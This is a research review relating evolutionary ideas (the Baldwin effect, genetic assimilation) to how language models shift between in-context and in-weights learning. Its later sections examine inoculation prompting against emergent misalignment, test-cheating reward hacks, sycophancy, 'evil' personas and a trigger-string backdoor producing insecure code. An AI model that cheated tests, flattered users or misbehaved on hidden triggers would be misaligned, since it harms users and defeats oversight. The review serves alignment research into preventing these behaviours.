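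For these small networks, then, the weights that produce a behaviour without a prompt are close to the weights that need one. This suggests that what Mayley called neighbourhood correlation may hold here, but the evidence comes from one simple numerical task. It also doesn't show whether training would find the weights that work without a prompt. Training with the prompt in place puts no particular pressure on the network to change in that direction, because the prompt already produces the behaviour.

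### What does not carry over

Selection and gradient descent can favour the same changes, but they get information about those changes in very different ways. Selection acts on one number for an entire life, the number of offspring, however many things the animal did well or badly. In supervised training, the algorithm calculates how each weight affected the probability of each word. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because one score often covers a whole response, but it still makes the particular steps in high-scoring responses more probable.

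The hiding effect also depends on differences between individuals, which a single model does not have. Their place is taken by differences between the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, and by the gap between its predictions and the data in supervised training. A population can carry many cryptic variants at once, but a single model carries only its own hidden tendencies, unless the developer keeps older versions.

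Training departs further from the Baldwin effect when a developer has a model write responses with a prompt, then trains it on those responses without the prompt. In the small model, a prompt with b = 5 produces the behaviour in 88 per cent of responses. If the developer trains on all of these responses without the prompt, the average push starts at 0.88 − 0.047, or 0.83, and continues until the unprompted rate is also 88 per cent. As in Lamarckian inheritance, the acquired behaviour is passed on directly, so training does not have to wait for a suitable inborn variation.

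The penalty for mistakes made while learning also differs. Grimmer models the Baldwin effect with birds that must learn to recognise predators and face a fixed risk of death each time they fail. If the risk is 10 per cent, a bird that fails 5 times while growing up has a 59 per cent chance of surviving, and one that fails 15 times has a 21 per cent chance, even if both recognise every predator by the end. Selection therefore favours birds with less to learn. Reinforcement learning that scores only a model's final answer has no such penalty, and resembles Mayley's posthumous assessment. Training on bulk text is closer to Grimmer's model because it scores the prediction of every word, including early words that have little context before them. All else being equal, it should more strongly favour storing information in the model's weights over relying on context to supply it.

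### The dispute over evolutionary analogies

Some writers think we can learn nothing about AI training from evolution. Their argument came from a debate about the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow across many fields and the methods that kept its aims aligned stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, in which evolution produced brains whose achievements then far outpaced evolution.

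Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human case had a cause that AI training lacks. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans pass some of theirs on through culture. Even if each generation passes on only one part in 10,000 of what it learns, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers train one large model and keep what it learns, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then slightly adjusting the starting point. Pope concludes that there is therefore no reason to mention evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration.

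Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this argument proves too much. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their number of descendants, almost everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the opposite observation must be some evidence for concern. Mowshowitz also doubts that the inner learning process has to be billions of times stronger than the outer one, since being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Finally, Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that do AI research, or write training data for their successors, look a lot like culture.

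In a reply, Pope says that an observation supports a theory only if it was more likely under that theory than otherwise. He argues that the sudden jump in human capabilities is therefore no evidence that such jumps are a general tendency. What individuals learned was lost when they died until culture let them pass it on, and that change would have produced the jump whether or not the tendency exists. He accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes, but thinks these play such different roles in each that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the other.

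Pope's reasoning is valid if his explanation of the human jump is complete, but Mowshowitz's example shows that few people can be so sure it is. Their disagreement is mostly about how suddenly abilities might grow, while the Baldwin effect raises a narrower question. Pope's standard of identifying a mechanism and checking whether AI training has it is useful here too. Hiding carries over, because when a prompt makes every attempt succeed, reinforcement learning has no differences in reward to learn from. This follows from the equations of training and doesn't depend on evidence from animals. The barrier between what an individual learns and what its descendants inherit does not carry over once a developer trains on prompted outputs. By this standard, fruit fly studies can suggest what to look for in a language model, but only experiments on models can show whether it is there.

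Language models resemble Pope's animals in one respect, because what a model learns in context disappears when the conversation ends. Training on long chains of reasoning, which has become common since Pope wrote, makes the resemblance a little closer, because the model can now take thousands of steps in context between weight updates. But the training algorithm can still adjust the probability of each of those steps, and evolution never had that kind of access to an animal's thoughts.

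Pope also offers his own rule, that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. This leaves open whether a conversation with the prompt and one without it are similar enough for the training to carry over. The overlap s is a way to measure that similarity.

### Four cases to test

The effect of a prompt on a disposition should depend on what the prompt does to the behaviour and on whether it is still in the context when the weights change. The following predictions come from the small model with complete overlap, so a low s may explain an experimental result that contradicts one of them.

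Suppose a developer gives a model helpful context throughout training, such as advice on writing code that works for any input. Supervised training should build less of the good behaviour into the weights than it would without the advice. In the example, the push is 0.12 instead of 0.95. Reinforcement learning should build the behaviour faster with the advice than without it at first, if the model rarely succeeds alone, and more slowly once the model succeeds fairly often. Withdrawing the advice partway through should give better unprompted results than keeping it to the end.

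A developer might instead keep a prompt that requests an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on tests, while training on data that contain it. Supervised training should again push the model only weakly towards the behaviour, which is now an advantage because the model learns less of a tendency to cheat when the request is absent. In reinforcement learning that rewards cheating, the same request could strengthen the push. If the model seldom cheats to begin with, a moderately effective request produces more cheating to reward, and the push rises from 0.045 to 0.105. Only a request strong enough to make the model cheat on nearly every attempt would weaken the push.

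Context can also suppress an unwanted disposition during training. Suppose a model cheats half the time, so that θ = 0, and an instruction to be honest lowers the log-odds of cheating by 5. With the instruction, the model cheats in 0.7 per cent of attempts, and the push against cheating in reinforcement learning falls from 0.25 to 0.007. The instruction masks the disposition, so the model would still cheat nearly half the time in a test without the instruction.

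In the remaining case, the developer uses a prompt to produce the behaviour and removes the prompt before updating the weights. The push is then strong whether the behaviour is good or bad, and the unprompted rate should rise towards the rate that the prompt produced, which would look like genetic assimilation. The small model cannot show whether the behaviour would also become entrenched, because its θ falls as easily as it rises.

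## Small transformers trained from scratch

A transformer that starts with random weights has to learn both what to store in them and how to use its context. Researchers can choose every example it sees, which makes small transformers useful for studying how these two kinds of learning compete. Ku and colleagues used them to test a principle from evolutionary biology. Plasticity should evolve where conditions change often and reliable cues reveal the current ones, and fixed traits should evolve where conditions stay the same. By analogy, a transformer should rely on in-context learning (ICL) when its task keeps changing and its prompts are accurate, and on in-weights learning (IWL) when the task never changes.

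### Two tasks with adjustable stability

In the first task, the model sees ten points on a sine wave and has to predict the wave's height at an eleventh position. The wave's amplitude and phase can change at every training step:

new values = α × old values + (1 − α) × fresh random values

If α is 0, every step brings an unrelated wave, and if α is 1, the wave never changes. Ku and colleagues call α the stability of the environment. They varied the reliability of the cues by adding random noise to the ten heights.

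The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character has a label of 0 or 1. Each prompt contains two labelled images, followed by a third whose label the model must predict. One of the first two always shows the same character as the third, so the model can either copy that image's label or use the one it learned for the character in training. Stability depends on how often the characters' labels change. Reliability is the chance that a label in the prompt is correct, and it ranges from 50 to 100 per cent.

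To find out which kind of learning a model relied on, the researchers gave it prompts whose examples came from a different task from the one it was currently training on. They then compared its answers with what the prompt implied and with what the training task implied:

score = error against the training task / (error against the prompt + error against the training task)

The score runs from 0, when the model relies only on its weights, to 1, when it relies only on context. A model whose answers differ by 0.1 from the prompt's answer and by 0.9 from the training task's answer scores 0.9.

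The experiment combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability in each task, and nine further settings varied the size of the character set, for a total of 273. Three runs of each setting produced 819 models, all four-layer transformers trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 128 prompts.

The results mostly followed the biological principle. In the sine-wave task, scores at the end of training were high when the waves kept changing and the points had little noise, and they fell steeply as α approached 1. In Omniglot, the reliability of the prompt mattered most until α reached about 0.95. Beyond that, the models moved towards stored labels unless the labels in the prompt were always right, in which case they still relied heavily on context even if no character ever changed its label.

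The sine-wave result is hard to interpret because raising α makes the waves more alike as well as slower to change. Each new amplitude and phase is a weighted average of the old value and a fresh random one, so over many steps their variance settles at (1 − α)/(1 + α) of its value for fresh random waves. At α = 0.8 this is one ninth, and a model that stored one average wave would do fairly well on all of them. Omniglot doesn't have this problem, since about half the characters have each label whatever the stability. It gave a similar pattern, so the main conclusion seems safe.

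### Which strategy comes first

The models often changed strategy during training. When the Omniglot labels were fixed, they typically used the prompt at first and gradually came to rely on stored labels. With sine waves at α = 0.8, they started with a stored approximation and later learned to use the prompt.

Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. To store Omniglot labels, a model has to memorise 1,623 separate facts, whereas copying a label from a matching image takes one fairly simple mechanism. For sine waves, memorising is easier, because a network can quickly store one curve, but using the prompt means fitting a new curve to ten points every time. They hypothesise that the easier strategy appears first, and that the environment determines which one is best in the long run.

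They measured how hard each strategy is to learn by the total error a model makes during training, since a model makes few early errors when the strategy is easy to learn. To measure each strategy separately, they used settings that strongly favoured one of them. Total error was lower for in-context learning in Omniglot and for in-weights learning on sine waves, as the hypothesis requires.

Two tasks are not many, so they also directly reduced the training needed to memorise the labels by using fewer characters. If characters are drawn at random, seeing all 1,623 at least once takes about 12,900 draws, but seeing all of a set of 100 takes only about 520. With α at 0.999 and prompts that were right 95 per cent of the time, models with the full set relied on context throughout. Models with 100 characters relied on stored labels at first, scoring below 0.2, and later switched to context.

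This is good evidence that the size of the character set affects which strategy comes first, but weaker evidence that the reason is how easy the labels are to learn. At α = 0.999, a character's label still changes about once every 2,000 steps, or 25 times in a run. Between changes, a model with 1,623 characters has to label each one about 160 times, and a model with 100 characters about 2,560 times. A smaller set therefore makes stored labels easier to keep up to date as well as easier to learn. An experiment with labels that never changed would separate the two explanations.

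The models also ended up using context with both sizes of set, so the experiment is evidence only about the strategy they started with. The later switch may be partly due to the training schedule, which made each update smaller as training went on. Towards the end, a model could no longer change its stored labels fast enough to keep up with the changes, while the prompt stayed 95 per cent accurate.

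### Why ICL fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer can learn to use its context and then stop doing so as training continues. Most researchers had assumed that in-context learning (ICL) would persist once it emerged. The team trained 12-layer transformers on prompts with eight labelled Omniglot images, three of which showed the same character as the query. Each character's label was fixed throughout training, so a model could either read the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. To test ICL, they gave characters new labels at random, which made stored labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the model's error on its training task continued to decrease. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had used the same settings in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before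 ICL peaked, whereas most of the 2023 runs lasted 50 million steps.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same early rise and gradual decline in newer models. So ICL may have persisted in Ku and colleagues' models with perfect prompts only because 50,000 steps were too few for it to fade.

Surprisingly, ICL fades even when it already solves the training task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches two images perfectly, because it always spreads a little weight over the rest of the prompt. This leaves a small error, which storing the labels reduces. Supervised training with a strong prompt behaves similarly in the small model from the previous section.

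Several changes to the data slowed the fading. ICL lasted longer when the 256,000 labelled images were divided among 12,800 characters than among 1,600, presumably because a model sees each character less often and takes longer to memorise it. Making some characters much more common than others also helped, but when the imbalance was extreme, ICL never appeared, because storing a few common labels was enough. ICL did not last longer in deeper models.

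The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which stopped the fading and kept the behaviour dependent on context for as long as the experiments ran. The penalty worked when applied to the image encoder or to the layers that other research has linked to stored facts, but not when applied only to attention.

*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple theory of the change from in-context to in-weight learning. Its idealised model contains one predictor that uses stored labels and one that uses the context, and for each input it follows whichever has the lower expected error. The stored-label predictor improves every time an input recurs, but the context predictor's error can't fall below a certain level if the prompt contains irrelevant labels. The model therefore switches to stored labels for common inputs first, and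 for rare ones once it has seen them often enough. The theory doesn't settle what happens when both predictors could do equally well. In the paper's experiments on that case, in-context learning sometimes lasted.

Competition can also work in the other direction, with stored knowledge delaying ICL. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyse a two-layer transformer that completes pairs of words. Some words are too rare to memorise, and common words usually have the same partner but occasionally have a different one. If r is the share of rare words and v is how often a common word has an unusual partner, then once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the push to learn ICL shrinks to a fraction

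r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. With r and v both at 10 per cent, this is 0.19, so about four fifths of the push disappears. The result holds for an idealised network with a very large vocabulary. It is the hiding effect with the roles reversed, because here the slow kind of learning hides the need for the fast one. Musat and colleagues also prove that repeating the relevant pair in the prompt strengthens the push in proportion to the number of repetitions.

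### Strategies that share parts

It is unclear why ICL should appear first if it later disappears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) give part of the answer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, where they examine a transformer small enough to analyse in detail. It had two attention layers and learned the fixed labels of 12,800 characters. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a query, and one of the images showed the same character as the query.

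The strategy that replaced ICL relied on both the weights and the context. The trained model did barely better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, so it had not simply memorised the labels. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the model still chose it 98.7 per cent of the time. It used its weights to recognise which label in the prompt belonged to the query. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

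Both strategies use the second layer to find the right label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. Under ICL, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can look for the label next to a matching image. Under the hybrid strategy, the first layer mostly processes each label by itself, and the second layer looks for the label that usually goes with the query's character. To check this, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in copies of the model saved throughout training with the final version. This hardly changed the behaviour of copies saved after the first stage of training, so the switch between strategies must have happened in the first layer.

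"Coopetition" is a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. The two strategies compete for the first layer and share the second. Singh and colleagues reproduce this in a small mathematical model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, each of which has a correct value to learn. ICL needs a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy needs d, b and c. If E₁ is the error of ICL and E₂ is the error of the hybrid, training reduces

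(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + a penalty for using a and d together

The list d has 160 numbers and the others have 20 each, which makes the hybrid slower to learn. The constant μ represents the small disadvantage ICL has even when the model has learned it perfectly. In simulations with μ = 0.1, ICL's error fell quickly and then rose again as the hybrid took over.

The formula contains a hiding effect, because the first term's push on d is proportional to E₁ + μ and ICL reduces E₁. With μ = 0.1, if E₁ starts at 1 and ICL removes it completely, the push falls 11-fold, from 1.1 to 0.1 times the slope of E₂. The push never disappears while μ is above zero, so the hybrid eventually wins. If μ is zero, perfect ICL removes all the error and nothing pushes the model to store anything. Mayley's equation gives the same result when learning carries no penalty.

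This suggested a way to make ICL last. In the original data, the matching image in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the query's character. Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, and ICL then persisted to the end of training. It also persisted in a 12-layer model, but that comparison is less decisive because ICL had not completely faded in the 12-layer run on the original data either.

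### How far the parallel with assimilation goes

Ku and colleagues compare the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation in Waddington's flies. The comparison fits the broad pattern, in which a response first depends on a cue and later depends on it less. But assimilation requires the response to appear without the cue, and in the coopetition experiment the model still needed the right label somewhere in the prompt, so its dependence on context had changed form. Ku and colleagues' score can't rule out something similar in their own models, because it measures which answer the model gives when the prompt and the weights conflict, not what it would do without examples.

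The earlier ability to handle new tasks from context may also partly survive overfitting. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) examines a three-block transformer that first learned this ability and then overfitted to its training tasks. Removing memorised information from the weights recovered roughly half of the performance on new tasks that the model had lost since its peak. The memorised information had therefore been masking part of the ability, and the rest was either lost or not recoverable by this method.

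In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether explaining the fading requires two separate strategies. In their task, each prompt gives examples of a straight-line relationship between several inputs and an output, with the relationship drawn from a limited set. The general and memorising solutions both use the context. The general solution fits a line to the examples. The memorising solution works out which training relationship the examples most resemble, so it predicts better on the training data but worse on new relationships.

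Turnbull and Simon write the memorising solution as a sum of increasingly complicated terms, and show that the sum of the first few terms nearly equals the general solution. Simple learning algorithms learn the simple terms first. A model can therefore reach the general solution before it memorises, so its ability to handle new relationships is a form of underfitting.

Turnbull and Simon's experiments support this. They trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 relationships, adjusting the sets to remove some of the statistical details that only the memorising solution uses. Removing most of one such detail delayed memorisation, and removing all of it kept the model generalising throughout training. The number of relationships was the same each time, so variety alone can't explain the difference. They proved their result only for this kind of task, and coopetition may still be the better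 explanation for Omniglot, where researchers have traced the switch to particular parts of the network. But if their explanation also holds for other tasks, the fading of ICL has little in common with assimilation, because the model is only learning finer details of its training data and no behaviour moves from the context into the weights.

### Whether early ICL helps later storage

A move from in-context learning (ICL) to in-weights learning (IWL) counts as a Baldwin effect only if the early ICL changes what the model later stores in its weights, for example by helping it store a difficult behaviour sooner. Ku and colleagues did not test this.

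The coopetition experiments found that help also runs in the opposite direction, since early development of the slow strategy makes the fast one, ICL, easier to learn. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels in every prompt so that only ICL could work, and a new network made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training, it learned quickly. That layer might have helped because its network had used ICL earlier in training, so they repeated the test with a network trained on data where ICL was useless. Its second layer also helped if they took it between about 10 and 32 million prompts into training.

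ICL could still help the hybrid strategy in turn, because it might develop the shared second layer sooner than the hybrid strategy would by itself. But the hybrid strategy got slightly worse for a short time as ICL formed, in both the mathematical model and the real transformer, which suggests some interference. A one-layer network can also learn a version of the hybrid, so ICL is not strictly necessary to learn it.

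A direct test would train two networks on the same data but prevent ICL in one of them, perhaps by stopping the first layer from attaching images to the labels that follow them. If the unrestricted network needed fewer prompts to reach the same accuracy with stored labels, early ICL would have helped it learn them. No experiment of this kind on transformers seems to have been published yet, although Mery and Kawecki's work on fruit flies had a similar design.

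The closest result is in Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*. They add helpful material to the context during training but don't train the model to reproduce it. They prove that, on a simplified multi-step reasoning task, this can exponentially reduce the number of training examples needed, provided the model is already capable of in-context learning. They attribute the benefit to more accurate weight updates. This resembles Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which learning gave evolution a gradient to follow. But Zhu and colleagues chose the helpful material themselves and started with a model that could use it. Ku and colleagues ask whether an ability that emerges on its own during training has the same effect.

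### From labels to dispositions

A stored Omniglot label is a poor stand-in for a disposition, because knowing one character's label doesn't help a model label the next. A tendency to cheat on programming tests, however, could show up in thousands of different exercises. A model could acquire such a tendency from a few examples, so how hard it is to memorise 1,623 separate facts may be a bad guide to how hard it is to store the tendency.

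In these experiments, the context supplies evidence about the right answer, so a model that ignores it makes mistakes, whereas an instruction such as "write a general solution" changes which of several possible answers the model should give. None of these tasks includes an instruction, or a behaviour that the model can already produce but its developer wants to discourage.

Developers also rarely start fine-tuning from random weights. An existing language model can already use its context, so it doesn't have to learn how. If the relative-cost hypothesis applies, such a model should rely on a helpful prompt from the first step of fine-tuning and store what the prompt provides in its weights only later, if at all. *Contrast Matters* (2026) gives some support for this kind of hiding. It compared three ways of choosing the context examples during fine-tuning, and IWL was lowest when they closely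 resembled the example the model was learning. However, it measured IWL by how little an irrelevant context changed the model's predictions, not by how much the model knew without any context.

Storing information in the weights can also weaken a full language model's use of context. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to memorise certain data, its ability to learn from context declined. A developer who trains a behaviour into the weights so that it no longer needs a prompt may therefore make the model less responsive to other prompts, including ones meant to correct it.

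## Fine-tuning with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour

Researchers can look for a hiding effect in full language models by giving them an instruction that produces a behaviour and then measuring how much of that behaviour further training stores in the weights. Two teams did this independently in October 2025 with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. They were Wichers and colleagues, whose experiment on cheating in programming exercises appears earlier, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). Both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

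If a model trained this way behaves well on ordinary prompts, this could be due to either the hiding effect or behaviour that depends on the request. The hiding effect predicts that a request protects better the more strongly it produces the behaviour before training. If the model merely ties what it learns to a cue, an irrelevant prompt should protect about as well if it is present throughout training.

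### Capitals without Spanish

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with every answer rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on every example. When tested without that prompt, the new model answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. Neither combination appeared in the training data.

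A model that had tied everything it learned to the prompt would have lost both habits, so this selectivity favours the hiding effect. The selectivity was imperfect, because asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well. Tan and colleagues write that this did not happen in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but their figures depend on the test prompt. The Qwen model trained with the request for Spanish gave capitalised English answers 75 per cent of the time under one neutral prompt and 35 per cent under another. The one trained with the request for capitals gave ordinary Spanish at least 96 per cent of the time under both.

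They also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, it later answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When they added a request for Spanish to the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French, and when they added a request for French to the French half only, it reliably answered in Spanish. This is weaker evidence for the hiding effect, because the training examples without a request were all in one language, and the model could have learned from those alone to use that language when nobody asks for the other.

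During training on capitalised Spanish, Tan and colleagues periodically asked Qwen2.5-7B ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O. They recorded the log probability of each possible answer, which is zero when the answer is certain and lower when it is less likely. When the training prompts included a request for Spanish, capitalised English answers such as "WATER" soon became almost certain, while the log probability of ordinary Spanish answers such as "Agua" levelled off early. The small mathematical model of prompted training described earlier predicts a slow rise instead of a plateau. These runs made only one pass through 2,000 examples, which may be too short to distinguish the two.

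### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may begin to express hostility to humans in ordinary conversation. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 with three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacks, and in the third the assistant only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Even training on the third dataset led to some misaligned answers.

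Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and then removing it greatly reduced the misbehaviour from all three datasets. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, took shortcuts on low-stakes tasks and expressed unpopular tastes. That is hard to explain if everything the models learned had come to depend on the prompt. The hiding effect fits better, since a request for malice may account for general ill will but does not specify which security holes to leave in a web application.

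Tan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the prompt mattered. A prompt saying that "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" protected well against emergent misalignment from insecure code. A placebo with almost the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not protect against it. Neither did a meaningless string of characters, so a constant cue was not enough.

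Small changes in wording also made a large difference. "You are malicious" almost eliminated the misbehaviour, but "You are evil" was much less effective. The hiding effect would explain this if "You are malicious" produces more misbehaviour in the original model, but checking that would require measuring each prompt's effect before training.

In another experiment, half of 12,000 training examples contained a special string and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. The model learned to misbehave when it saw the string. A general request for malice protected against this much less than a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when an unusual token appears. This makes sense if the prompt has to account for the data, because the general request calls for malice in every example and half were harmless.

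One preliminary result fits less well. A model trained on lists of numbers can pick up a preference for owls if the model that wrote the numbers was prompted to love them. After such training, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent. Adding prompts about loving owls during training prevented the increase, but so did a prompt about hating them, while a prompt about loving birds did not. A prompt about hating owls should not make the model more likely to prefer them. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give extra weight to the word "owl", which any prompt containing the word would account for.

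### Alice and Bob

If a prompt protects by producing the trait, then a new phrase should work as an inoculation prompt once a model has learned to connect it with the trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with one of the two names in every prompt, and tested it with neither name.

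Training under Bob's name reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. Training under Alice's name reduced the learning of capitals, but less than the explicit instruction did. The log probability of ordinary Spanish answers levelled off at an average of about −5, or a probability of 0.7 per cent. Each name reduced the learning of the trait that the model associated with it. The names were equally familiar, so familiarity cannot explain why they affected different traits.

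In a second version, the first stage taught the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob. The second stage trained it on German answers under one of three system prompts, and Tan and colleagues then tested which language it used as Bob:

| First stage | Prompt during training on German | Language used as Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant" | German |
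| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You always speak German" | Spanish |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are Alice" | Spanish |
| None | "You are Alice" | German |

The last two rows suggest that Alice's name protected Bob's Spanish only because the model already associated the name with German. But leaving out the first stage also meant that Bob had never learned Spanish and the model had no practice in treating the two names differently. A better control would teach Alice to speak French in the first stage and then train on German under her name. If the protection depends on the model already associating her name with German, Bob should lose his Spanish.

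### Do stronger requests protect better?

Wichers and colleagues tested the main prediction of the hiding effect more directly. They measured how much unwanted behaviour each candidate prompt produced in the original model, then trained with that prompt and measured how well it had protected. They did this for four kinds of training data:

| Training data | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation between strength and protection |
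|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | Mixtral Instruct | Code that passes only the given test | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths questions | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Harassment | 0.69 |

All four correlations have the predicted sign. Their squares indicate that between about a third and four fifths of the variation in protection is associated with the strength of the prompt. The correlations are probably higher than they would be among relevant prompts alone, because the comparisons include neutral and unrelated instructions. Those would score low on both strength and protection even if strength made no difference among relevant prompts.

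A request for the unwanted behaviour may need to be precise. In the maths training data, the user always proposed the right answer, and the model learned to praise the user and agree. Training with prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise afterwards, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. In the restaurant reviews, a prompt that described the same bias for food or shoe size instead of ambiance also worked much worse.

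The main exception came from the programming exercises. None of the requests made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, but they still protected it. Wichers and colleagues say the model didn't cheat because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because requests for rude replies worked on the same model in the Reddit experiment. An instruction to write deliberately narrow code may be harder to follow than an instruction to be rude.

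In the small mathematical model, a request that has no effect gives no protection. The hiding effect can therefore explain this case only if the request began to work during training. This is plausible, since the researchers think the language model also learned from the cheating examples to follow instructions. The model may instead have associated the cheating with the request. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, protected much less, but that doesn't rule this out, because a model may associate cheating more easily with words about cheating.

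Protection also seemed to weaken with longer training in preliminary experiments on the programming and Reddit data. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the request, and suggest mixing in other examples of instruction-following to preserve that understanding. A simpler explanation, based on the small mathematical model, is that the request slows the learning of the unprompted behaviour without stopping it. The extra examples should keep the protection from fading if Wichers and colleagues are right, but not if the request only slows learning.

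### How much carries over to ordinary prompts

Wichers and colleagues also propose a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose that training continues until the model, with the request in its prompt, shows as much of a trait as the training data. Then

change without the request = k × (level in the data − level with the request before training)

Here k is the share of the change from training that carries over when the request is removed. It plays a similar role to the overlap s in the small mathematical model. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for playfulness, the training data score 80, and a request raises the model's score to 70 before training. Training with the request then adds only 10 points. If k is 1, all 10 carry over, so the model scores 30 without the request, compared with 80 after ordinary training.

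To test this, they had GPT-4.1 mini write responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and fine-tuned the same model on them. The inoculation prompt asked for one of the traits. Across two datasets, two requests per dataset and eight measured traits, k was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for the largest changes. This suggests that prompted training can carry over almost completely, but the conditions were favourable. The prompts with and without the request differed by as little as one adjective, and the responses were on similar topics. A long system prompt about malice might give a much lower k.

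The formula also implies that requesting one trait reduces how much the model learns of any other trait the request happens to produce. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model learned nearly all the playfulness in the data and almost none of the brevity. But when the wanted trait was empathy and the unwanted one was playfulness, asking for playful responses also prevented the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the request already produced both traits.

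### Looking at the training signal

If a request for the behaviour leaves less to learn, it should make the training responses more probable under the model. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Shifting the Gradient*, using Qwen2.5-7B and training data full of cruel and manipulative advice. Before training, the requests made each token (a word or part of a word) of the responses about 1.4 times as probable on average. Neutral prompts made the same tokens slightly less probable.

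The results after training followed the same order. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for "evil" after ordinary training and 31.6 after training with a choice of three requests for evil. Neutral prompts left 95 per cent of the trait and random sentences left 97 per cent, in line with the placebo results from Tan and colleagues. Requests for sycophancy left 66 per cent of that trait on average, but this varied widely between prompts.

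As the hiding effect would also predict, the requests made little difference when Grant and colleagues trained an already strongly evil model further on evil data, lowering its final score by less than one point. A request that makes the data unsurprising removes the pressure to learn the trait but doesn't train away a trait the model already has. Single prompts did somewhat better in a moderately evil model, lowering its score by 4.8 points compared with continued ordinary training.

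Grant and colleagues then found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates evil responses from harmless ones, and measured how far training pushed the activity in that direction. The push was strong at the start of ordinary training and close to zero when the prompt asked for evil responses. But removing the push in that direction during ordinary training left the model almost as evil, with a score of 89.6 instead of 90.0. Removing it during inoculated training didn't weaken the protection either. So the push along this direction is weaker during inoculation, but that doesn't explain why inoculation works. The model can evidently learn the trait through other directions, which the measurement did not cover.

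Some of their results suggest that the behaviour became conditional on the prompt. A single fixed request protected better than a request drawn at random from several. The average sycophancy score was 5.6 with a single request, 41.1 with a request drawn from three and 94.1 with none. This fits conditional behaviour because a fixed prompt is an easier cue to tie a behaviour to. If requests protected only by making the trait probable, several equally strong ones should protect about as well as one.

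The same requests also suppressed a harmless habit they did not mention. In a version of the data written entirely in capitals, ordinary training led the model to use capitals 99.4 per cent of the time. Training with the three requests for evil cut this to 54.8 per cent, and training with a single request blocked the habit. A request for evil does not make capitals more likely, so the hiding effect can't account for this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* gives a likely reason. If every example of a wanted trait comes with the inoculation prompt, the data contain no evidence that the trait should appear without it.

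In Tan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models trained with a prompt that asked for malice still learned to write insecure code. The training methods may explain part of the difference. Grant and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the responses, and found that this increased the suppression of other traits.

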